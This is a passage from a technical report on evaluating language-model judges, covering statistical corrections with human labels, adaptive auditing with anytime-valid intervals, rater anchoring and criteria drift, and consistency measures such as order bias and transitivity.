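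This is a worst case, and a judge doesn't need high agreement to rank models correctly if its errors are random. In another experiment on MMLU, a simulated judge used the right answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. Because its errors were unrelated to any model's mistakes, it shrank the differences between models but kept their order almost perfectly. The accuracy of a ranking therefore depends on whether the judge's errors affect some models more than others, which a single agreement rate cannot show.

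### When a judge can save more than half

The factor-of-two limit does not apply if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge with a reference answer or a set of software tests may make far fewer errors than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes $\epsilon$ times as many errors as the model, with $\epsilon$ below one, the limit rises to $2/\epsilon$. A judge that makes a tenth as many errors as the model could in principle reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of 20.

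The actual saving is usually smaller. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 98%, so it makes a tenth as many errors as the model. The correlation formula then gives a saving of a factor of about 8.5. This is still a large gain. It suggests that a developer evaluating a strong model should put more effort into making the judge's task easier than into collecting more of its verdicts.

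Scores with more detail than pass or fail also help, but less. Dorner and colleagues repeated the MMLU test using the probabilities that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to each model's answer instead of the judge's single choice. This increased the savings for every model. The savings stayed below a factor of two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker, but just exceeded two for Llama 3 70B. A second theorem shows that the limit still holds for prediction-powered inference with such scores if the judge is no better than the model after calibration.

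For ratings, a single weight may not use all the information the judge provides. If people see little difference between answers that the judge rates 1 and 2 but a large one between 2 and 3, the developer can estimate the average human score for each rating separately. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, this gave narrower intervals than a single weight whenever the relationship between the judge's ratings and human scores was uneven.

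Another option is to divide the items into groups and correct each group separately. A judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger in some subjects, where the limit would not apply. On MMLU, the saving rarely exceeded a factor of two. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, it stayed below two in all 57 subjects. When those models judged GPT-4, the saving exceeded two in six subjects with one judge and in a single subject with the other.

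Grouping items can also make it more reasonable to assume constant error rates. If a judge is more lenient towards long answers, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating its error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group and averaging the results. Each group then needs enough labels. The theorem also doesn't cover labelled items that were chosen instead of drawn at random.

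### Assuming the judge's error rates

The limit also disappears if the developer already knows the judge's error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, proved that the variance is then that of the human labels alone divided by

$$1 + \frac{n}{m}\rho^2$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge has seen and $m$ the number of human labels. This keeps growing with the number of judge verdicts. In the running example, $\rho^2$ is 0.385, so with 10,000 judge verdicts the 200 human labels would be worth about 4,050. The margin of error would fall to 1.5 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the earlier corrections came from having to estimate the error rates.

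If the assumed rates are wrong, though, collecting more verdicts does not shrink the resulting error. Suppose the developer assumes a specificity of 70% when it is really 65%. The judge passes 68% of answers, and the correction gives 63.3% instead of 60%, an error of more than twice the stated margin. An error in the assumed specificity skews the corrected figure more when more answers are bad, and an error in the assumed sensitivity skews it more when more answers are good.

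Shen and colleagues propose a compromise called constrained maximum likelihood. It chooses the values of the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within set ranges. Narrow ranges reduce the variance but risk excluding the true values, while wide ones have little effect.

By default, the method sets the range for each error rate to a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels, so the ranges narrow as labels accumulate. Because this adds no outside knowledge about the judge, the gains are small. When Llama models judged whether comments were toxic and whether chatbot answers were unsafe, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with weighted prediction-powered inference. A 9% reduction is equivalent to about 10% more labels.

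Grouping items by the judge's confidence and using separate ranges for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The proofs cover only fixed error rates, not ranges estimated from the same labels, so the evidence for this version comes from experiments.

A developer could instead take the ranges from an earlier evaluation with many more labels. This could save far more new labels, but the judge's error rates may not carry over, as in Fiedler's biology comparison, where they differed sharply between two models. If the ranges are wrong, the estimate without constraints becomes more accurate once there are enough new labels, because its error keeps shrinking while the bias from the wrong ranges remains.

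## Organising the human part of the evaluation

Statistical corrections to a judge's totals treat the human labels as correct. Whoever runs the evaluation still has to decide which items people label, what the raters see while they work, and what to do when the criteria or the models change. Mistakes in these decisions can bias the labels, and the corrections can't remove that bias.

### An evaluation loop

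Suppose that a company's chatbot writes 10,000 answers a month. The company can evaluate them in a repeating cycle, in which the judge labels everything and people label a sample:

| Step | What happens | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | The judge gives a verdict on every answer | Versions of the judge and prompt, verdict, confidence |
| Sampling | Each answer gets a probability of human audit, and a random draw decides | The probability and the result of the draw |
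| Auditing | People label the drawn answers | Each rater's first label, what the rater saw, version of the criteria |
| Updating | The company recalculates the pass rate and the confidence threshold for accepting verdicts | Estimate, interval, threshold, and the labels behind them |
| Revising | Raters discuss disagreements, and the company rewrites unclear criteria | Old and new wording, and which earlier labels need redoing |

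Most of these records are hard to reconstruct later. The company needs the audit probabilities to correct for a sample that contains too many hard answers, and the version of the criteria to tell whether two labels mean the same thing.

### Choosing which answers people check

In a plain random sample, many human labels go to answers that people would almost certainly accept. Adaptive auditing gives uncertain answers a higher probability of human review and updates these probabilities as labels come in. The reviewed answers are then harder than the rest, so their average label is misleading, but evaluators can correct for this because they know each answer's probability of review.

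Take two answers. People would accept the first, which counts as 1, and reject the second, which counts as 0, so the true pass rate is 50%. The company uses the judge's verdicts to predict each label. An answer that nobody audits counts as its prediction. For an audited answer, the company divides the prediction's error by the audit probability and adds the result to the prediction:

| | First answer | Second answer |
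|---|---|---|
| Human label | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Audit probability | 20% | 80% |
| Value without an audit | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Value with an audit | 0.9 + 0.1/0.2 = 1.4 | 0.4 − 0.4/0.8 = −0.1 |
| Average value | 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1 | 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0 |

People audit the first answer only one time in five, so its error has to count five times when they do. With this weighting, the average of the two values is correct in the long run, at 50%. A plain average of the audited labels would come to about 14%, because people audit the second answer much more often.

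For $n$ answers, let $f_t$ be the prediction for answer $t$, $y_t$ its human label and $\pi_t$ its audit probability, and let $R_t$ be 1 if people audit it and 0 if they don't. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[f_t + \frac{R_t}{\pi_t}\,(y_t - f_t)\right]$$

With equal audit probabilities, this is essentially unweighted prediction-powered inference. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as each prediction is fixed before its answer is labelled. Every answer needs some chance of being audited. If that chance is only 1%, an audit multiplies the answer's prediction error by 100, so a single surprising label can shift the estimate substantially. Adaptive methods therefore set a minimum audit probability.

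*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best audit probabilities for estimating an average. Within upper and lower limits, the probability of auditing an answer is proportional to the standard deviation of its human label, given everything known before the audit. That standard deviation is 0.5 for an answer with a 50% chance of acceptance and 0.14 for one with a 98% chance, so people should audit the first about 3.6 times as often. The method audits uniformly until it has at least 30 labels, then uses them to estimate which answers have unpredictable labels.

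Under this rule, human labels go to answers that people disagree about as well as to those the judge has little information about. Lail's method avoids answers that people disagree about because it is designed to estimate how people would split on each item. But when a total is based on one label per audited answer, disagreement among people also makes the total more uncertain.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

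A company that watches the labels come in will want to stop collecting them as soon as the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval does not account for this repeated checking. If the company checks ten times, at evenly spaced points, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the intervals will miss the true rate. With a 95% anytime-valid interval, the chance of ever missing it is at most 5%, however often the company checks.

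Gao and colleagues construct such intervals from imaginary bets. To test whether the true pass rate could be 70%, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against that figure on each new answer. If the rate is 70%, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The interval contains every rate that the gambler has bet against without reaching $20.

Gao and colleagues tested the full method on Chatbot Arena by estimating how often DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with users' votes, which was truly about 62% of the time. The method chose audits using information from three cheaper judges, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method, and about 1,970 for an interval of 7 points. For the share of news headlines that contained misinformation,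 it needed 616 labels instead of 742 for a 10-point interval. They put the overall saving at roughly 10% to 25%.

Much of the reduction in labels may come from how the method calculates intervals rather than from which answers people check. In a simulation where both used the same interval calculation, adaptive auditing needed 10% fewer labels than uniform auditing to reach a 6-point interval. When both used uniform auditing, the new calculation needed 36% fewer labels than an anytime-valid version of prediction-powered inference to reach a 7-point interval. A company that finds adaptive auditing too complicated could therefore check answers chosen uniformly at random and still get much of the benefit.

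The simulation also tested auditing wherever the judges disagreed, which did markedly worse than uniform auditing. But the simulated judges' scores gave almost no sign of which answers people found hardest to judge. Disagreement between real judges may be more informative, since Kohli's panel was wrong far more often on split votes than on unanimous ones. Such disagreement could still help predict which labels are uncertain.

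Being able to stop at any time requires more labels. If the company fixes the sample size in advance, about 360 randomly chosen human labels give an ordinary 95% interval 10 points wide for a rate of 62%, without using an LLM judge. The anytime-valid method needed 870 labels, more than twice as many. In the simulation, about 2,000 labels gave an anytime-valid interval 5.4 points wide, while the same method with a single check at the end gave one 3.4 points wide. Anytime-valid intervals are therefore most useful when the company cannot plan the sample size, for example because it wants to stop as soon as one chatbot is clearly ahead.

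Adaptive auditing also makes it harder to choose a threshold for accepting the judge's verdicts. The binomial bound assumes that every confident verdict is equally likely to enter the calibration set, which is no longer true. The simplest solution is to set aside a small uniform sample for choosing the threshold.

### Errors and ambiguity in human labels

All these calculations treat the human label as correct. High agreement among raters is not enough to justify this assumption, because raters who see the same incomplete evidence can make the same mistake. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), three people assessed 100 records of AI agents using tools and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.877. They saw only a description of what the tools should return. An automatic check with access to the true tool outputs disagreed with the human majority on 18 of the 85 records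 it could verify. The outputs supported the check in 16 of those cases and were ambiguous in the other two.

The automatic check's agreement with the human majority had a kappa of 0.53, about the same as that of GPT-4o mini working without the outputs. A company that chose its judge by agreement with people would have seen no reason to prefer the check. Before treating human labels as the reference, the company should give raters the evidence they need to label correctly.

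Some items have more than one right answer, however much evidence the raters see. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between people, because a single rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for the same comment. Most rating tasks make raters pick one answer, which hides this. Suppose that raters who find both answers reasonable pick each half the time:

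| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Pick "toxic" when forced to choose | Find "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Second comment | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |

Suppose a website removes any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. If raters must choose a single answer, a comment that meets this threshold can get the same ratings as one that doesn't. Guerdan and colleagues prove that these forced choices determine how many raters find each answer reasonable only if the instructions fully specify what to do when several answers fit. In a yes-or-no task, adding a "maybe" option for such cases is enough to determine those numbers.

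Forced choices can also make a good judge look bad. If a judge and a rater both find two answers reasonable, but the judge picks "toxic" and the rater picks "not toxic", they appear to disagree. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge chosen by its agreement with forced choices could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen by their method. In a toxicity task with eight judges, their measure ranked Mistral Small first, while agreement with forced choices ranked it second worst and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.

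These results depend on an assumption about which answers raters would accept. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the other acceptable answers, using a range of rates they had measured in the judges. The experiments therefore show how large the problem could be, but don't measure it with real raters. A company can measure it by asking people for both a forced choice and all the answers they would accept on a small set of items. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

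### A judge that agrees with the average better than people do

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) compared a judge with individual raters on a subjective task. The benchmark tests whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. OpenAI's o3 scored the responses by deducting points for listed faults. A group of 468 crowdworkers also scored 900 of the responses, giving each an average of 5.2 ratings.

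The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The judge's agreement with the mean human score was 0.583, while individual raters' agreement with the other raters' mean was only 0.320.

o3 may have been a better rater than a typical crowdworker. It came closer to the shared opinion, and the researchers tended to side with o3 when they inspected its disagreements with people. They suggest that crowdworkers may have lacked expertise or time. If so, replacing a single crowdworker's score with o3's would usually be an improvement.

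The other reading is that single crowdworkers are a weak baseline, because each one's scores contain random variation that averaging removes. If any two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.2, one rater's scores would have a correlation of about 0.32 with the mean of four others. A judge that always gave the shared opinion would have a correlation of about 0.75 with the mean of five raters. The comparison is rough because alpha is not a correlation, but it suggests that a judge can easily beat single raters and still miss much of what raters agree on. The researchers' preference for o3's verdicts is also limited evidence, since they wrote the list of faults it applied.

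The result supports using o3 in place of one crowdworker, but not in place of a panel of them, and it does not show whether the crowd's average is the right standard. Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth here and recommend experts, such as teachers for the part of the benchmark on learning.

### Criteria that change during grading

Raters may also change their standards as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this, after a study in which nine practitioners built automatic checks for GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to do some grading to work out what those criteria were.

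Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that most items being proper nouns was enough. One of them said twice that they gave a bad grade only to be consistent with their earlier grades. The study was small and each session lasted about an hour, so it shows that drift happens but not how common it is in long projects with trained raters.

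If 60% of outputs pass under the strict rule and 80% under the looser one, a set of labels split evenly between the rules gives a pass rate of 70%, which is wrong for both. The company should therefore regrade earlier items when it changes a criterion, or exclude them from the estimate. It can reduce regrading by having raters look at some outputs before anyone settles the criteria. The two participants who graded outputs first found this very useful, and another, who had not done so, suggested that everyone should start with at least 20 examples.

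Later projects have made revision part of the process. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which describes the labelling of multilingual text, an expert used refined guidelines to relabel items on which people and a language model had disagreed. This caught some human mistakes, such as missing that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker. But reviewing only disagreements favours the model, because nobody rechecks the items on which it and the annotators made the same mistake. The expert should also review a random sample of the agreements.

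### Raters who see the judge's verdict first

To save effort, an evaluation can show raters the judge's verdict and ask them to correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this approach in a preregistered experiment with 410 people and over 7,000 annotations. The raters marked which themes, such as reasons for accepting or refusing a COVID-19 vaccine, appeared in quotes from community conversations. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

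The suggestions did not save time. Raters of the New York conversations averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. Raters with suggestions generally felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels to evaluate the models, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

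The themes were open to interpretation, so some of the changed labels may have been improvements, but the labels were no longer an independent check. In the running example from the previous section, the judge passes 66% of answers when the true rate is 60%, and 200 unbiased human labels show the 6-point difference. If raters accept the judge's verdict in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, the labels show a difference of only 3 points. The corrected pass rate is then 63%, the judge's agreement with people appears to rise from 82% to 91%, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not fix either error.

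In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators saw the model's output only after they had recorded their own judgment. A company can do the same and keep the labels annotators give before and after seeing the output, using the first to measure the judge and the second to find what the annotators missed.

### When the judge or the chatbot changes

An unchanged judge can become less accurate as the models it evaluates change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by training nine judges, using three methods on each of three open models. Each judge had to pick the correct one of two answers to an olympiad-style mathematics problem. The older answers came from models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones from models that solved 42% to 50%. A verdict counted only if the judge picked the correct answer in both presentation orders.

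| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judges trained on older answers, when they move from older to newer answers | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Judging newer answers, after training on newer instead of older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Judging older answers, after training on newer instead of older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Judging new answers to unfamiliar instead of familiar questions | −10.2 to +0.6 |

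A mismatch with the training data probably explains part of the loss in the first row. Better models' mistakes may also be harder to spot, but that would not explain why eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did worse on the older ones. Training three of the old judges further on newer answers reduced the loss in the first row from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

Unfamiliar questions often reduced the judges' performance more than answers from newer models did. Singh and colleagues tested small judges on answers from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and measured correctness, not human preference. Large models prompted to act as judges have no judge-training set that can become outdated, but their error rates can also differ between the models they evaluate, as Fiedler's biology comparison showed.

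Recalibration is cheaper when only the judge changes, because the company can reuse its human labels if the raters did not see the old judge's verdicts. If the auditing was adaptive, the company must also have kept the audit probabilities. When the chatbot changes, the company needs new labels and must restart any interval it began on the old chatbot's answers, because the method of Gao and colleagues assumes that the mix of answers stays the same.

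The Chatbot Arena figures give a rough estimate of labelling time. At three minutes per label, the 870 labels needed for an anytime-valid interval 10 points wide would take about 44 hours, and the 1,970 needed for one 7 points wide would take about 99 hours. A fixed sample of 360 labels would take 18 hours.

A company might prefer to check first whether the judge has become less accurate. If the judge used to agree with people on 82% of answers, a random sample of about 270 new labels has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 6 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a drop of 1 point with the same reliability takes more than 9,000 labels. Because small losses will usually go unnoticed, collecting some new human labels after every major update is safer than waiting for signs of a problem.

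## Measuring whether a judge agrees with itself

Researchers have also looked for ways to test a judge without human labels, such as checking whether its verdicts contradict each other. If a judge prefers one answer today and the other tomorrow, at least one verdict is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### Four kinds of consistency

Suppose a judge evaluates three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. When A is shown before B, let $v(A,B)$ be 1 if the judge prefers A, −1 if it prefers B, and 0 if it declares a tie. Let $s_A$ be the score it gives A when it evaluates A alone.

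| Kind of consistency | Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | $v_1(A,B) = v_2(A,B)$ for two identical calls | The judge prefers A to B, then B to A |
| Order | $v(A,B) = -v(B,A)$ | The judge prefers whichever of B and C comes first |
| Transitivity | If $v(A,B) = 1$ and $v(B,C) = 1$, then $v(A,C) = 1$ | The judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Scores and choices | $\operatorname{sign}(s_A - s_B) = v(A,B)$ | The judge scores A 8 and C 6, but prefers C to A side by side |

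The consistency rate is the share of pairs, or of triples for transitivity, that meet the condition. If swapping the order changes the verdict on B and C but not on the other two pairs, order consistency is 67%.

Repetition tests don't detect a judge that always picks the first answer, but order tests do. None of the four kinds of test detects a judge that always prefers the longer answer and scores answers by length.

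A judge that can declare ties may reasonably call A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefer C to A. For example, this would happen if answers A, B and C had true quality scores of 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8, and the judge could detect only differences of at least 0.5. Some researchers nonetheless count this pattern as a violation of transitivity.

### Repetition and order

Giving the same verdict when a prompt is repeated is the easiest consistency test for a judge to pass. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0, which removes most random variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had repeat reliability above 0.95, but favoured one answer position by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points respectively beyond an even split. The bias was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 points for GPT-5.4.

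A judge that picks the first and second answers about equally often can still be affected by order, because it may favour the first on some questions and the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini mostly chose the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is close to even, but order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29. The preferred position can also change with the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found that when GPT-5.4 mini's verdict depended on the order, it favoured the first text 97% of the time when judging readability and 3% of the time when grading essays. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second on 794 pairs and whichever came first on one.

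It is therefore better to count changed verdicts pair by pair. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this for four judges that had to choose a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. If the judge may declare ties, order consistency is

$$\frac{C + T}{N}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders, $T$ the number of ties in both orders, and $N$ the total. A judge that calls everything a tie scores 100%, so $C/N$ should be reported too.

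Two verdicts on the same pair, one in each order, can also show how strong the order effect is. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) records each verdict as a margin for the first position, from +2 for "much better" to −2 for "much worse". If $v_1$ is the margin with A first and $v_2$ the margin with A second, the preference for A is $(v_1 - v_2)/2$ and the preference for the first position is $(v_1 + v_2)/2$. A judge that gives +2 and then +1 prefers A by 0.5 and the first position by 1.5. Averaging over both orders cancels the preference for the first position, but the method is less accurate near the ends of the scale.

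### How cycles arise

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 20 models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. They ran each comparison twice in each order, averaged the judge's probability of preferring the first model, and treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. The table shows how often verdicts on three models' answers violated transitivity, with and without the tie rule.

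| | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models far apart in quality | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Three models of similar quality | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity more often when the models were similar. Most violations by either judge involved ties, and true cycles were rare. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate does not mean that it judged well. Other fixed biases, such as a preference for length, are transitive, and Xu and colleagues suspect that such biases decided its verdicts once averaging had removed the order effect.

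Violations were more common when answer order affected the judge's preferences. With the three similar models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences stayed the same after every swap on 217 instructions, and only one of these had a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588. Answers of similar quality make both order effects and violations more likely, so this alone does not prove that one causes the other. Using both orders, instead of picking one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, which is better evidence of a causal link. The reduction was smallest for the three similar models, where violations were most common. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, using both orders slightly increased violations, because its opposite verdicts often averaged out to ties.

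The researchers' second proposed cause is that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for completeness. The single violation among the 217 instructions unaffected by order is weak evidence for this. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing raised the number of unaffected instructions from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of violations from 68 to 153.

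### What cycles do to rankings

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often the judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. If the judge's preferences are not transitive, the ranking can depend on the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each one as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and two rankings gave the same rank to 61% of models on average. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) argues that the choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of judge.

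A ranking can change without the judge being at fault. Suppose the judge ranks three models in the order A, B, C on one question, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third. Its verdicts are transitive on every question, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three questions.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each model a strength $\theta$ such that

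$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

Twenty models make 190 pairs. The reported rank correlations imply that the following numbers of pairs were in a different order from Chatbot Arena's ranking:

| | No correction for length | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Every model against every other | 30 | 13 |

The tournament helped, but correcting for the judge's preference for long answers helped much more, even though that preference causes no cycles. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 19 match-ups in a full tournament. Matching each new model with opponents of similar strength takes about 5, and the resulting rankings were almost as good.

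### Using probabilities to reduce contradictions

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of inconsistency. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs on which the judge's scores do not match its side-by-side choice. The non-transitivity ratio is the share of groups of four or five answers that contain at least one violation of transitivity, including violations that involve ties. This ratio rises with group size because larger groups contain more triples. Gupta and Kumar found a cycle in 33% to 67% of documents, but each document had eight summaries and therefore 56 triples.

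To reduce conflicts, the method asks the judge for a score out of 100 and takes the mean of its score distribution instead of the most likely score. When the judge compares two answers, the method adds each verdict's probabilities from both orders, much as SCOPE does to measure confidence. Suppose that when answer A comes first, the judge gives A an 80% chance of being better, B 15% and a tie 5%. When A comes second, it gives A 40%, B 55% and a tie 5%. The usual method records a tie because the two verdicts conflict. The new method chooses A because the totals are 120 for A, 70 for B and 10 for a tie.

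| Judge | Conflict ratio | Non-transitivity ratio, groups of four | Choices that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Much of this improvement comes from having fewer ties. If a judge gives two answers a 4 and then prefers one of them, the conflict ratio counts a contradiction, even though the difference may just be too small to show on a five-point scale. Mean scores almost never tie, so these conflicts disappear. The usual method also records a tie whenever the judge's preference changes with the order of the answers, and Brocai and Becker cite the TrustJudge paper as showing that ties cause 85% to 90% of transitivity violations.

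Breaking ties also raises agreement with the reference, because a tie counts as wrong whenever the reference has a winner. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, violations fell by almost three quarters, but agreement rose by only 1.2 points. Like SCOPE, the method needs token probabilities.

### Grading judges without human labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, go further by using consistency to grade the judges. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, for a total of 19,500 verdicts across all the questions. This costs less than $7 with a cheap model. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version.

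Pair instability is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed:

$$\min_{O} \sum_{i \ne j} \mathbf{1}\bigl[v(i,j) \ne p_O(i,j)\bigr]$$

Here $O$ is a possible ranking and $p_O(i,j)$ is the verdict it implies. If, with three answers again, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A whichever answer is shown first, pair instability is zero and order violation is 2, because both verdicts on one pair have to change to fit a ranking. If the judge always prefers A to B and B to C, but picks whichever of A and C is shown first, pair instability is one third and order violation is 1.

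| Judge | Pair instability, easy | Pair instability, hard | Order violation, hard | Scores match choices, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% | 6.1 | 28.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 | 40.3% |

Order violation measures little beyond pair instability. Each pair with a changed verdict requires at least one correction, so order violation is at least 15 times pair instability. This minimum makes up at least 89% of order violation for all 13 judges on both versions.

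Feng and colleagues give two reasons for using these measures to grade judges. One is that the correct verdicts must fit a ranking, so a judge's order violation is a lower bound on its number of errors. This is true, but the number of errors can be much higher. A judge that always prefers the longer answer has an order violation of zero, no matter how often it is wrong.

The other reason is that judges with lower pair instability tended to make fewer errors on two tests with known answers, with rank correlations of 0.80 on LLMBar and 0.89 on RewardBench 2. But the 13 judges ranged from small models to some of the best of 2025, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that consistency can distinguish between judges of similar strength. How consistent a judge appears also depends on the kind of consistency measured. Gemini 2.5 Pro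 was the least affected by order, but on the hard version its scores matched its choices less often than did those of Llama-3.1-8B, the judge most affected by order.

Pair instability fell by 16% when the judge wrote one set of criteria per question and applied it to every pair. This suggests that shifting criteria cause some of the contradictions, but a judge can also apply poor criteria consistently. Feng and colleagues found pair instability of 14.5% and 33.2% among people, and concluded that human labels are unreliable too. But different people judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people.

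### Consistent but wrong

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. But when compared with the average of nine people's scores, Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 and Qwen's only 0.340. Llama was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate, overrating answers by an average of 23 points, compared with 9.5 for Qwen. Both judges are old, and a very weak model wrote all the answers, so the gap between consistency and accuracy may not be the same size for current judges.

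Newer models also repeat their mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions that had been reworded, translated or otherwise altered. The models answered questions rather than judging answers, but the method is the same for a judge.

| | Observations | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
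| Inconsistent answers | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one, so inconsistency is a useful warning. But inconsistent answers were rare, and a developer who checked only those would miss the 60% of errors that were consistent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* likewise found that a model's agreement with itself predicted correctness only weakly to moderately, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59.

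### Close pairs and distant pairs

Inconsistency does little harm when two texts are close in quality. In a Bradley–Terry model, if two texts differ in strength by 0.1, the better one should win 52.5% of the time, so a reversed verdict is hardly surprising. If they differ by 3, the better one should win 95.3% of the time, and a reversed verdict is strong evidence of an error. Brocai and Becker argue that the usual consistency measures are misleading because they count both reversals equally.

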